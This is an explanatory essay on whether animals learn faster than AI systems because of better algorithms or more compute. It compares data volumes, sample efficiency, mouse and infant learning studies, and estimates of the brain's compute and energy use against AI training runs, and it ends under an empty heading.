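# Do animals learn faster than AI because of better algorithms or because of more compute?

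## What would it mean for an algorithm, or for compute, to be missing?

People and other animals learn many skills from far less experience than artificial intelligence (AI) systems do, and they handle the physical world more easily than robots do. Researchers disagree about why. Some think AI is missing an algorithm, a way of learning that brains have and current machines don't. Others think current methods would catch up with larger models and more computing power.

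Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer at New York University and the company AMI Labs, lectured at Brown University in April 2026. In his slides, *World Models* (2026), he asks why AI can write code, pass the bar exam and win at the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't clear a dinner table, clean a house or learn to drive in 20 hours of practice. He adds that any ten-year-old can clear the table and fill the dishwasher without training, and that 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours.

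His "can't" already needed some qualifying. Earlier in 2026, a humanoid robot from the Californian company Figure emptied and refilled a dishwasher in one four-minute run without human help, according to Futurism's *New Helix Video Shows Robot Loading and Unloading Dishwasher Pretty Damn Well*. The evidence was a company video from a single kitchen, and the robot's training had included more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. By September, Figure's robots were finishing 56% of their trials at tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. General-purpose language models do much worse with dishes. In November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them steer a simulated humanoid, and they got five dishes into the rack in 90 dishwasher trials, according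 to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. The puzzle remains, but it is now less about whether a robot can do the job at all than about how much practice it needs and how reliably it works in a strange kitchen.

### How AI systems learn

Nearly all the systems in this dispute are neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. The adjustable numbers in a network are called parameters, and people often compare a parameter with a synapse, the junction between two neurons. Training means changing the parameters to reduce error. If a network labels a photograph of a cat "dog", the training program calculates which small change to each parameter would have made "cat" more likely, makes those changes and goes on to the next photograph. The arithmetic this takes is compute, which researchers count in FLOP. One FLOP is one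 addition or multiplication of two numbers.

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average about three quarters of an English word. "Unhelpful", for instance, might become "un" and "helpful". In pretraining, the broadest stage of training, the model learns to predict large amounts of general data. Given "the cup fell off the", it should put a high probability on "table". After pretraining, a model can also pick up a task with no change to its parameters, which is called in-context learning. If someone types three invented words with their invented plurals, and then a fourth word alone, the model will usually produce a plural that fits the pattern.

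In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. For a network that plays a video game, the reward can be the score. For a language model, it often comes from an automatic checker. The model attempts a problem hundreds or thousands of times, the checker picks out the correct attempts, and training makes those more probable. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that this works only if the model already has some chance of finding a right answer.

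Reinforcement learning is model-free when the system learns only which actions pay off. Model-based reinforcement learning adds a world model, a learned predictor of what happens next given the present state and a possible action, so that the system can try out a move in prediction before making it. (LeCun's own remedy for the dinner table is a world model, of a particular kind.)

### What sample efficiency measures

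Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Patel treats it as one definition of intelligence. But it is undefined until we specify what the learner already knew, as a small calculation shows.

Suppose a player must identify which of 1,024 possible rules governs a card game by asking yes-or-no questions, each of which rules out half of the remaining rules. The player needs ten questions, because 2^10 is 1,024. A second player knows from similar games that only four of the rules ever occur, and so needs only two questions. The second player is five times as sample-efficient, although both use the same algorithm. They differ only in their prior, which is what a learner knows or assumes before seeing the data for a task.

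The time a 17-year-old takes to learn to drive also depends on where we start counting. It is 20 hours from the first lesson, but roughly 100,000 waking hours from birth, during which the driver learned to see, judge distances and guess what pedestrians will do. Both counts are valid, but a network that starts from random parameters should be compared with the newborn, and a network with broad pretraining with the teenager.

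Patel replies that even if pretraining only brings a model level with an educated adult, the model should then learn the next skill easily. He argues that it doesn't, since AI companies hire hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading schemes, whereas a programmer doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language. This comparison is fairer than the one with driving lessons, because the model and the programmer have both already been educated. But it leaves out in-context learning. A good language model can often use an unfamiliar software library straight away if it is given the manual. A model therefore has at least two sample efficiencies, a poor one when it learns by changing its parameters and a much better one when it learns from its current input. People who quote a single ratio between humans and AI have usually picked one of them without saying so.

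Sample efficiency is also easy to confuse with compute efficiency or energy efficiency. A program that trains on the same recorded game eight times instead of once uses about eight times the compute but no extra data, so it can gain sample efficiency by using more compute. Energy use also depends on how many joules the hardware uses per operation, so a better chip can do the same training run, with the same data and FLOP, on less electricity. We can't directly infer how much data a learner needs from the brain's 20-watt power use.

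### The two explanations and a test between them

According to the scale explanation, current methods, or modest extensions of them, would learn as fast as animals given enough compute and large enough models. Current methods would still learn more slowly even then, according to the algorithmic explanation, because a learning method is missing.

The scale and algorithmic explanations predict different results from the same experiment. Suppose a machine gets the same data and prior as an animal, and we then raise its compute by enlarging the network, going over the data more often or planning longer before each action. If the scale explanation is right, the machine's error on the task will fall to the animal's at some finite amount of compute. If the algorithmic explanation is right, the machine's error will level off above the animal's, and more compute won't reduce it further. Patel expects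 the error to level off. He reads the existing scaling laws (fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute) as a sign that people are on a different curve.

Nobody can run the experiment in this pure form, and two parts of it are ambiguous. One is the phrase "modest extensions". If a laboratory adds a world model to a robot, lets it practise for a thousand imagined hours per real hour, and the gap closes, the missing thing could have been the world model or the extra compute. To find out, the laboratory would also have to run the old method with the large compute and the new method with the small compute. If both of those fail, an algorithm and compute were missing together, which is possible even though it fits neither simple answer.

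The word "enough" also needs a definition, because a believer in scale can answer every failure by asking for more compute unless someone names an amount beforehand. A natural choice is the amount the brain uses. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP per second, or 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP over the roughly one billion seconds before the age of 30. He argues that leading AI systems already use more compute than this and much more data, so the brain must have better algorithms, at least for some tasks.

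That conclusion is weaker than the algorithmic explanation. Suppose a machine with a child's data and a child's inheritance fell short at 10^25 FLOP and succeeded at 10^28. The brain's algorithm would then need less compute, but the scale explanation would still be true. Erdil also reaches his conclusion by elimination. He credits algorithms with whatever differences in performance compute and data don't explain, so anything that evolution supplies is counted as part of the algorithm. And "more data" is true of text but not of handling cups, which no robot has had more experience of than a person has.

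### Other things that could be missing

The data may differ in kind. A child gets sights, sounds and the results of its own movements, while a language model gets mostly text. Salvador reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of household trials when their training included the company's dataset of human behaviour, and 9% when it didn't. This comparison isolates the effect of the data fairly well, but one company's result on its own robots is weak evidence of how much adding more such data would help.

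Animals also inherit priors. A foal can stand within hours of birth, when it has hardly had time to learn how from experience. If such inheritance explains most of the gap, then comparisons that count only experience after birth overstate how good the animal's learning algorithm is, and the useful question is what evolution passes on and whether engineers can supply it some other way.

Bodies and sensors also matter. Robot hands are a handicap. In the Artificial Analysis test, every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf involved squeezing it between the palms with the fingers open. The software between the model and the motors also affects performance. Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment in which the same language model stood three bottles upright in 5 of 10 attempts with the original controls and in all 10 with better ones. But we can test the hardware separately by having a person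 control the robot remotely. MarketWatch's *Can a $55,000 robot load the dishwasher?* (2026) describes humanoids from the company Tau cleaning a reporter's apartment while people a few miles away steered them, partly to collect training data. If a person can clean an apartment with those hands and cameras, the hardware can't be the only thing stopping a machine from doing it.

### Where the dispute comes from

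The argument over compute began in the early 1970s between Hans Moravec, then a student, and his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI (Moravec, 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*). Moravec was trying to get a computer to see in stereo and found the machine hopelessly slow for it. McCarthy held that existing computers, which did about a million operations per second, were sufficient and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

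In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec observed that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This is now called Moravec's paradox. His explanation was that perception and movement had evolved over a billion years, and abstract thought over perhaps less than 100,000. That explanation alone doesn't favour either algorithms or compute, since a billion years of evolution could have produced better algorithms, richer priors or simply a lot of neural machinery for seeing and moving.

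In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that there is anything to explain. He argues that nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks, and that because researchers ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines or hard for both, the tasks left are bound to be easy for one and hard for the other. He is right about the selection, but it doesn't change the narrower fact that robots need far more practice than children to handle dishes.

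Moravec supported his case for compute with a calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times per second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 100 trillion instructions per second. He expected cheap machines that powerful, and humanlike robots, in the 2020s.

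The hardware has more or less arrived. Erdil rates a single H100, a data-centre chip, as similar to the brain in raw processing power, although it costs far more than the $1,000 Moravec had in mind. Robots have improved a great deal but still fall short of the ten-year-old at the dinner table, so the speed of the hardware running them was at most part of what was missing. The retina calculation leaves out the compute used for training, which is the main factor in today's scale explanation.

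Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote the best-known text on that side. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI and finds the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built in human knowledge, which helped for a while, and then general methods with much more computation overtook theirs. Sutton's claim is about which algorithms to look for. He names search and learning as the methods that keep improving with compute, and wants researchers to build in only "meta-methods" that can discover the world's complexity for themselves. Someone can therefore agree with the whole essay and still believe that one such method is missing, although people often cite it as if it said that algorithms don't matter.

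The best-known statement of the opposite case is *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), by Lake, Ullman and colleagues. They argue that machines need causal models of the world, an intuitive grasp of physics and other minds, and the ability to build new concepts from old parts and to get better at learning. Their main example is Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player jumps between moving ice floes to build an igloo. DQN, a model-free network, trained on 924 hours of play and scored less than 10% as much as a professional gamer did after about two hours of practice. A later variant reached 96% of the professional's score, but it also used hundreds of times as much experience. In informal experiments, two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play and matched the professional's score within 15 to 20 minutes.

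A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because people come to the game with years of relevant experience and DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point, since people never start from scratch and machines should face the same learning problem. They left open whether the early knowledge is innate or learned. If it has to be built in by hand, Sutton's history counts against the programme. If a general method can learn it from earlier data, then DQN lacked a prior in Frostbite, and the 924 hours are weak evidence about whether the learning algorithm was at fault.

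## How much more data do AI systems need than people and animals?

Data is easiest to compare for language, because people and language models both take it in as words. A child hears about 100 million words by the age of 12 or 13. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026) uses this figure for English-speaking children up to about 12, and examines a small language model trained on the same number of words, including conversation transcripts, subtitles from children's television and simplified Wikipedia articles.

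The figure may be too high. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, cites an estimate that children under four hear a few million words a year from adults. At that rate, a child would hear tens of millions by age 12. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour, and gets about 200 million tokens by adulthood. The psychologist Karen Adolph gives almost the same rate in HuffPost UK, 2,150 words an hour for middle-class infants. The estimates for a child differ by a factor of a few, which hardly matters because the training sets are so much larger.

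Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, or 11 trillion words, which is roughly 110,000 times what the 12-year-old has heard. A later Meta model, Llama 4 Scout, used 40 trillion tokens, which raises the ratio to 300,000. Patel says the leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, and he puts the ratio at close to a million. But his own figure of 200 million tokens for a person gives a ratio of 50,000 for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and 500,000 for one trained on 100 trillion, so a million is right only for the largest training sets in his range.

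Some published ratios are much too low. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) puts the difference at three to four orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but the same sentence cites 15 trillion tokens and 100 million words, which are five orders apart. The LessWrong post gives four orders of magnitude, even though the model it describes was trained on tens of trillions of tokens.

The ratio of 100,000 or more still isn't a ratio of sample efficiencies, because the model and the child end up with different abilities. A model that has read 15 trillion tokens can discuss contract law and organic chemistry in several languages, which no 12-year-old can do. To compare their sample efficiencies, we would have to know how many words a model needs to use language as well as the child does. That could be far fewer than the model was trained on if most of its training text goes toward things the child never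 learns. The direct test is to train models on the amount of language a child receives, as *Baby Scale* (2026) did. The models' grammar improved acceptably with more data, but their knowledge of the world improved less than it did with synthetic text.

### Counting what a child sees

Most of what reaches a child's brain isn't words. LeCun has argued for years, using a simple calculation, that if we count vision, a child has taken in more data than a language model.

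LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, starts from the two optic nerves, which together have about 2 million fibres. He assumes that each fibre carries 10 bytes per second and that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in its first four years, or about 11 hours a day:

2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds per hour ≈ 1.15 × 10^15 bytes

LeCun assumes the language model is trained on 10^13 tokens at 2 bytes each, or 2 × 10^13 bytes. By his figures, the child receives 57 times as much data, which he rounds to 50, and passes the model's total after about 300 waking hours, or less than a month.

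By September 2025 LeCun had changed three of the inputs. In his slides (LeCun, 2025), each fibre carries about 1 byte per second, the model reads 3 × 10^13 tokens, and a token takes 3 bytes. The child now gets 1.1 × 10^14 bytes and the model 0.9 × 10^14. LeCun used these numbers again at Brown in April 2026, still concluding that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model. But the child's total is now only about 1.3 times the model's, down from 57 times, and that difference is well within the uncertainty of the inputs. By July he was describing the two amounts as about the same, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

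The change from 10 bytes to 1 makes the biggest difference, and the lower number is based on a good measurement. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) recorded from guinea pig ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. They showed the retina short films that imitated natural motion, such as objects moving past or the eye darting around, and repeated each film 60 to 100 times to separate firing that depended on the picture from firing that varied at random. Depending on its type, a cell sent 6 to 13 bits per second, where one bit can answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. The guinea pig's whole retina, with about 100,000 ganglion cells, would send about 875,000 bits per second. A human retina has about ten times as many cells, so it would send about 9 million, if human cells behave like a guinea pig's.

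A byte is eight bits, so LeCun's original figure of 10 bytes per second was about eight times too high, and his current one is about right.

The LessWrong post corrects the 2024 version of the calculation and extends it to age 12. It uses 10 bits per second per fibre and counts the second eye as adding only 20%, because both eyes see mostly the same scene. This gives 12 million bits per second, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits over roughly 200 million waking seconds, which is 300 terabytes (a terabyte is 10^12 bytes). The largest open text training sets contain 40 trillion tokens, which take up 80 terabytes at 2 bytes each. By this estimate, the 12-year-old has received about 4 times as much data.

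The retinal figure in that comparison measures information, whereas the figure of 2 bytes per token measures disk space. English is quite predictable, so someone who has read the sentence so far needs only about 4 bits to learn which token comes next. Measured this way, the text shrinks to 20 terabytes and the child's lead grows to a factor of 15.

| Calculation | Child's visual data (bytes) | Model's text (bytes) | Child's lead |
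|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun in 2024, to age 4 | 1.15 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^13 | 57 times |
| LeCun in 2026, to age 4 | 1.1 × 10^14 | 0.9 × 10^14 | 1.3 times |
| LessWrong post, to age 12, text as stored | 3 × 10^14 | 8 × 10^13 | 4 times |
| LessWrong post, to age 12, text as information | 3 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^13 | 15 times |

The child's lead is larger in the last two rows than in LeCun's current numbers mainly because the child in those rows is older. For a four-year-old, the same corrections give a ratio of the child's data to the AI's of about 1 if text is measured by its stored size, and 4 if it is measured by its information content.

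Even the factor of 15 is probably too high. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as an independent channel, although neighbouring cells carry some of the same information, and their method can't detect repetition over long periods. It counts a full hour of bits when a child looks at the same kitchen for an hour, even though the child receives very little new information. The count for text excludes predictable information, but the count for vision still includes most of it. So I'd summarise the corrected calculation as roughly equal amounts of data, give or take a factor of ten.

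Patel also counts sensory data, but in tokens. He estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, far fewer than the tens of trillions a model gets. Spread over about 360 million waking seconds, 100 billion tokens is roughly 280 tokens per second. At 16 bits per token, the corrected retinal stream would be about 750,000 tokens per second. The two rates differ by a factor of more than 2,000, almost entirely because of how finely images are divided into tokens. A token is a reasonably natural unit for text, but engineers choose how many to use for an image, and nobody knows how much of the optic nerve's output a child's brain learns from.

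What the byte count does establish is that children aren't short of data in the way the word count suggests. It doesn't establish that the volume of data is why they learn quickly. LeCun's own slides contain an awkward comparison here. V-JEPA 2, a video model from researchers who share his approach, trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times the four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours. He credits the V-JEPA models with "some level of common sense", which is a good deal less than he credits to the four-year-old. (The comparison isn't clean, since the model watched other people's recordings and the child chose where to look.)

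### People born blind or deafblind

Patel argues that sensory data doesn't explain why people need far fewer words than AI systems. Blind and deaf people may lack knowledge tied to the missing sense, but their general intelligence is the same as everyone else's. If the visual stream were what made people intelligent, people who never had it should be much less intelligent.

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes puts numbers on the argument in a comment on the LessWrong post. He thinks more than 99% of the sensory data going to the brain is visual and more than 99.5% is visual or auditory, though he says he didn't double-check these figures and that how to calculate them is controversial. He wants any table comparing children with language models to include rows for blind and deafblind people, and he wants the images in the models' training data counted.

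We can roughly answer his first request. If 300 terabytes of vision is 99% of the data a sighted 12-year-old has received, a blind 12-year-old has received about 3 terabytes and a deafblind one about 1.5. The stored text of a large training set is then about 27 times the blind child's data and about 50 times the deafblind child's. By this estimate, the model has received more bytes as well as more words than either child, so the rough parity from the previous calculation no longer holds.

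But the result depends heavily on the 99% figure. The LessWrong post guesses that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of body position might together add as much data as vision. If that's right, a blind child still gets about half as much data as a sighted one, and it would be no surprise that losing the other half does little harm. The two guesses about the non-visual senses differ by a factor of about 100, and neither comes with a measurement. I think a weaker form of Byrnes's argument still holds. Most of the data in LeCun's calculation is visual, and people manage without vision, so human-level intelligence can't require that much visual data.

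Patel's argument about deaf people is less convincing. He says that those who communicate only by signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language and still become fully intelligent. But a deaf child whose parents sign fluently sees a great deal of language, and Patel gives no count of signs. His point is stronger for deaf children who grow up with little signing around them, but he would also have to show that the shortage doesn't harm them.

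The main reply to the argument from blindness is that blind children still have touch, action and social contact. A blind child picks things up, drops them, bumps into furniture, and asks questions that somebody answers. These experiences may take few bytes, but many of them result from something the child just did. Another commenter on the LessWrong post similarly argues that people can look for the information they lack and get feedback on their own mistakes, whereas pretraining mostly consists of material that somebody else produced. On this view, the blind child has lost a large amount of data but kept the most useful kind. That would preserve the idea that AI systems lack the right data, but it would mean giving up LeCun's argument from volume.

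Language can also make up for some missing sensory experience. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 adults born blind and 59 sighted adults about the appearance of objects. They hypothesized that blind people infer what things look like from abstract causal knowledge. A person who knows what an object is for and how it is made can work out something about its colours without having seen one. This counts against the claim that nobody can learn about the visible world from words. But it also implies that words are useful because the learner already has a causal understanding to fit them into, and a text-only model has to get that understanding from text too.

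### Mice learn some things quickly and others very slowly

So far the comparison has been about total experience. People who call animals fast learners usually mean only that an animal picks up a new task after a few tries. Whether that's true depends on the task, even within one species.

In *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021), Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues connected a mouse's cage to a dark maze and left the animal alone overnight. The corridors branch six times between the entrance and 64 dead ends, one of which had a water spout. Ten thirsty mice, with no training and no hint that the maze contained water, all found the spout in less than 35 minutes. After about ten drinks, they could navigate to it efficiently. The direct route takes six correct choices among three options, so a mouse choosing at random would get it right on average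 once in 729 attempts. To check that the mice weren't following a scent trail, the researchers rotated the maze for four of them, and three went to the correct spout on their first entry.

Mice learned slowly in *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* (Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues, 2021), a study by a group of laboratories called the International Brain Laboratory. Each mouse looked at a screen with its head held still. When a striped patch appeared on the left or right, the mouse had to turn a small wheel to bring it to the middle, for a drop of sugar water. Of the 206 mice that started, 140 became proficient, after an average of 10,800 trials over 18 days. The fastest needed 1,000 trials and the slowest 43,000. Some of this practice was on faint patches, but even reaching 80% correct on the easily visible ones took about 7,400 trials.

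A neural network that needed 7,400 examples to learn which way to turn a wheel when stripes appear on the left would look like a typical case of poor sample efficiency. So would the third of the mice that never became proficient at this task.

Rosenberg and colleagues compare the maze and wheel tasks by how much information a mouse has to learn. The route to the water requires six choices with three options each, which is 6 × log2(3), or 9.5 bits. The wheel task requires about 1 bit. By their figures, a mouse learns about one bit per reward in the maze and about one bit per 5,000 rewards in the wheel task.

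I think that difference is real but exaggerated by counting only rewards. A mouse in the maze makes about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour and gets water for very few of them. If it needs an hour of exploration to learn the route, it makes about 200 decisions per bit, compared with roughly 10,000 trials per bit for the mouse at the wheel. Counting decisions instead of rewards therefore reduces the gap from a factor of 5,000 to about 50. *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that the unrewarded decisions matter. It found that untrained mice could solve a three-dimensional maze within a few rewards, and its computational modelling suggests that much of the learning happens before the first reward, while the animal builds a model of its surroundings. Researchers normally count every step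 a reinforcement learning system takes, so counting only the mouse's rewards makes it look far more efficient than it is by comparison.

Much of the remaining factor of 50 is probably because mice are burrowing animals, better prepared for a network of dark tunnels than for a wheel and a screen. *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* found that mice had to learn the layout of an arena, but not that a short route to shelter is better than a long one. Zheng and colleagues also tested mutant mice without a neocortex or hippocampus, the brain regions usually credited with rapid learning. These mice explored less efficiently and so learned later, but they still solved the maze and remembered it for weeks. Mice don't seem to owe their skill at mazes to a general ability to learn fast, since they take 18 days to learn the wheel task.

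### How much practice walking takes

Human infants also need a lot of practice, which adults tend to overlook because it doesn't happen in lessons. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?*, Adolph, Cole and colleagues (2012) recorded infants aged 12 to 19 months during free play. The infants averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour. One new walker fell 69 times in an hour, according to HuffPost UK. At the average rate, if a toddler is active for half of its waking time, it takes about 14,200 steps and has 102 falls a day, the totals given in the Daily Mail's *Mini marathons*.

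Over three months, that is about 1.3 million steps and 9,000 falls. The infants improved a great deal after they started walking, taking more steps, going farther and falling less. But they learned through massive repetition, and they had already spent about a year seeing, reaching and, in most cases, crawling. For a fair comparison, a robot would also need a million steps and several thousand falls before we called it a slow learner.

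## What does a 20-watt brain show about how much computing learning needs?

People often cite the brain's low power use as evidence that it has a better way of learning than AI. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so over the first 18 years of life (5.7 × 10^8 seconds) it uses 1.1 × 10^10 joules, or about 3 megawatt-hours. The average American household uses 29 kilowatt-hours a day (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), so the same energy would run the household for less than four months.

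Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a language model xAI released in July 2025, took about 310 gigawatt-hours. That is 98,000 times the brain's total. Epoch multiplied 246 million H100 chip-hours by about three-quarters of the chip's 700-watt maximum, doubled the result to cover other equipment in the data centre, and added a fifth for cooling and power conversion. The number of chip-hours is the least certain figure, because xAI's public statements about its training are vague.

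This ratio compares a whole data centre with a bare brain. But a brain needs a body to feed it and keep it cool, and *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) counts the whole body's 100 watts as the power used for human learning, which reduces the ratio to 20,000. Comparing the bare brain with only the data centre's chips gives a ratio of 40,000. xAI can also copy the trained parameters onto any number of machines, whereas each child has to learn to talk from the beginning.

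Even with a perfectly fair energy ratio, we couldn't tell how good the learning algorithm is, since energy use also depends on the hardware. A machine could use 98,000 times as much energy as a brain because it does 98,000 times as many operations, because each operation uses 98,000 times as much energy, or because of a mix of the two. Only the number of operations depends on the algorithm, so we need an estimate of the brain's compute.

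### Estimating the brain's compute

For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts. He asks how many FLOP per second would be enough to do every cognitive task a brain can do, given the right software. This differs from asking how many FLOP the brain performs, since neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic. He compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. You might work out that 100,000 bricks would be enough without knowing the smallest number that would work.

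His main method multiplies the number of synapses by how often a signal arrives at each one and by the arithmetic needed to represent that signal:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second

A spike is the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends to other neurons. Many older estimates assumed about 100 spikes per second, but recordings from living brains mostly show rates below 10, and the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain 100. An energy calculation that Carlsmith relies on gives an average of 0.16 spikes per second for neurons in the cortex. If that average were 1.8, spiking would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. The brain's 20 watts are therefore some evidence about how much it computes, because they limit how often its neurons can fire.

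The low figure of 1 FLOP per spike treats a synapse as a single number. When a spike arrives, the receiving neuron's voltage goes up or down by that amount, which is one addition. But the effect of a real synapse builds up and fades over some milliseconds, and one published estimate allows 40 FLOP for this. Carlsmith's high figure of 100 FLOP covers that and leaves some room for whatever else the simple picture omits.

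Determining when each neuron fires also takes computation. A simple model, which adds up inputs until they cross a threshold, takes 5,000 to 13,000 FLOP per second for each neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP per second for a brain of 100 billion neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the flow of different ions through the cell membrane, takes about a million per neuron, or 10^17 in total, which is the top of the range.

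Carlsmith thinks it is more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain. He gives less than a 10% chance that this requires more than 10^21. He warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned toward low estimates.

### What dendrites might add

These numbers could be wrong mainly because of dendrites, the branching fibres on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. Dendrites can combine signals, so that two inputs on the same branch have a different effect from the same two inputs on separate branches. A simple model of the neuron omits this and treats dendrites as wires that carry signals to the cell body. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that imitating a single cortical neuron takes a small neural network with at least two layers, one for the dendrites and one for the cell body.

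Modeling dendrites needn't add much computation. Carlsmith works through an example suggested by Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now the head of Anthropic. A neuron with 1,000 inputs and no dendrites takes 1,000 additions plus about 10 FLOP for the firing rule, or 1,010 FLOP in total. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply a rule of their own, the total is 1,120. Because dendrites form a tree, there can't be more branch points than inputs, which limits the increase to about a factor of 11. But this limit assumes that the model already updates every input at every time step. If it does arithmetic only when spikes arrive, but has to recalculate the branches every millisecond, dendrites could multiply the computation by 100 or 1,000.

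A far higher estimate comes from Beniaguev and colleagues (2021), who measured how large a neural network has to be to imitate one neuron. They fed random inputs to a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron and trained networks to predict its voltage and spikes to the millisecond. This took seven layers with 128 channels each. The neuron model included NMDA receptors, whose effect depends on the local voltage, so nearby inputs can amplify one another. With those receptors removed, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Carlsmith calculates that the seven-layer network takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second, so 100 billion of them would take 2 × 10^21, or two million times his best guess.

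Human neurons may be even harder for artificial networks to imitate. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, networks of every depth tested were worse at imitating a model of a human neuron than a model of a rat neuron. Human cells have larger and more complicated dendritic trees, and their NMDA receptors respond more steeply to voltage.

These experiments measure how hard a neuron is to imitate, which could be very different from how much useful computation it does. Carlsmith compares this to a hurricane, which takes a supercomputer to predict but can't do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, teaching a living neuron a task that their seven-layer network could do, such as recognizing handwritten digits. If a single cell could learn that, the high estimate would look much more plausible. The AI researcher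 Paul Christiano told Carlsmith he was very sceptical that one could. The seven-layer network may also be larger than necessary to imitate a neuron, as its designers expected.

The brain's power use alone barely limits how much it could compute, so it doesn't rule out the high estimate. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information. By one calculation that Carlsmith cites, 20 watts could power about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second at that limit, which is 20 million times his best guess for the brain's FLOP per second.

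### Eighteen years of a brain and one training run

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and in 2026 still listed it as the largest known training run. Since the training used 310 gigawatt-hours, that is 4.5 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. For different estimates of the brain's compute, we can now split the factor of 98,000 in energy between the number of operations and the energy used per operation.

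| Brain compute (FLOP per second) | Brain's total by age 18 (FLOP) | Grok 4's compute, relative to the brain's | Brain's operations per joule, relative to Grok 4's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 (low) | 5.7 × 10^21 | 88,000 times | 1.1 times |
| 10^15 (central) | 5.7 × 10^23 | 880 times | 110 times |
| 10^17 (high) | 5.7 × 10^25 | 9 times | 11,000 times |
| 2 × 10^21 (from imitating neurons) | 1.1 × 10^30 | 1/2,300 | 220 million times |

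In every row the last two columns multiply to about 98,000, so a tenfold higher estimate of the brain's hardware advantage means a tenfold lower estimate of the difference in operations. On the central estimate both differences are large, and the brain uses less energy partly because it does fewer operations and partly because each one uses less energy. Hardware explains almost none of the energy difference on the low estimate and nearly all of it on the high one.

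Training Grok 4 took more compute than a brain uses by age 18, even at the high end of Carlsmith's range. To match it, the brain would have to do about 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, nine times his high figure. Ostrovsky gives about 10^26 FLOP for recent leading language models, 175 times the central estimate for a brain by age 18. Training compute for such models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, so the newest ones have probably used more.

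That is good evidence against the simplest version of the scale explanation, in which AI learns slowly because its training uses less total compute than a childhood. It doesn't show that the brain's learning algorithm is 880 times better, because the two learned different things. Grok 4 learned far more facts, programming languages and mathematics than any 18-year-old knows, while the 18-year-old learned to see, walk and use a fork. The count for the brain also starts at birth, which leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the newborn's brain. Counts of AI training compute have a similar gap. Ostrovsky shows that final training runs took less than a quarter of research and development compute at each of three companies, and the rest went to things like experiments and abandoned models.

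The totals also don't show how much compute goes into each token. On the central estimate, a brain does 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP while the person hears and reads about 200 million tokens, by Patel's count. That is nearly 3 × 10^15 FLOP per token. A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP on 50 trillion tokens would use 10^13 FLOP per token, almost 300 times less. Most of the brain's compute goes to things other than language, but even if language gets only a tenth of it, the brain does about 30 times as much work on each token as the model does. So a believer in scale can reply that AI has plenty of compute but uses too little of it on each token. We would need experiments with AI, not just the brain's total, to find out whether a machine that did more work on each token would need less data.

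### Why brains need less energy per operation

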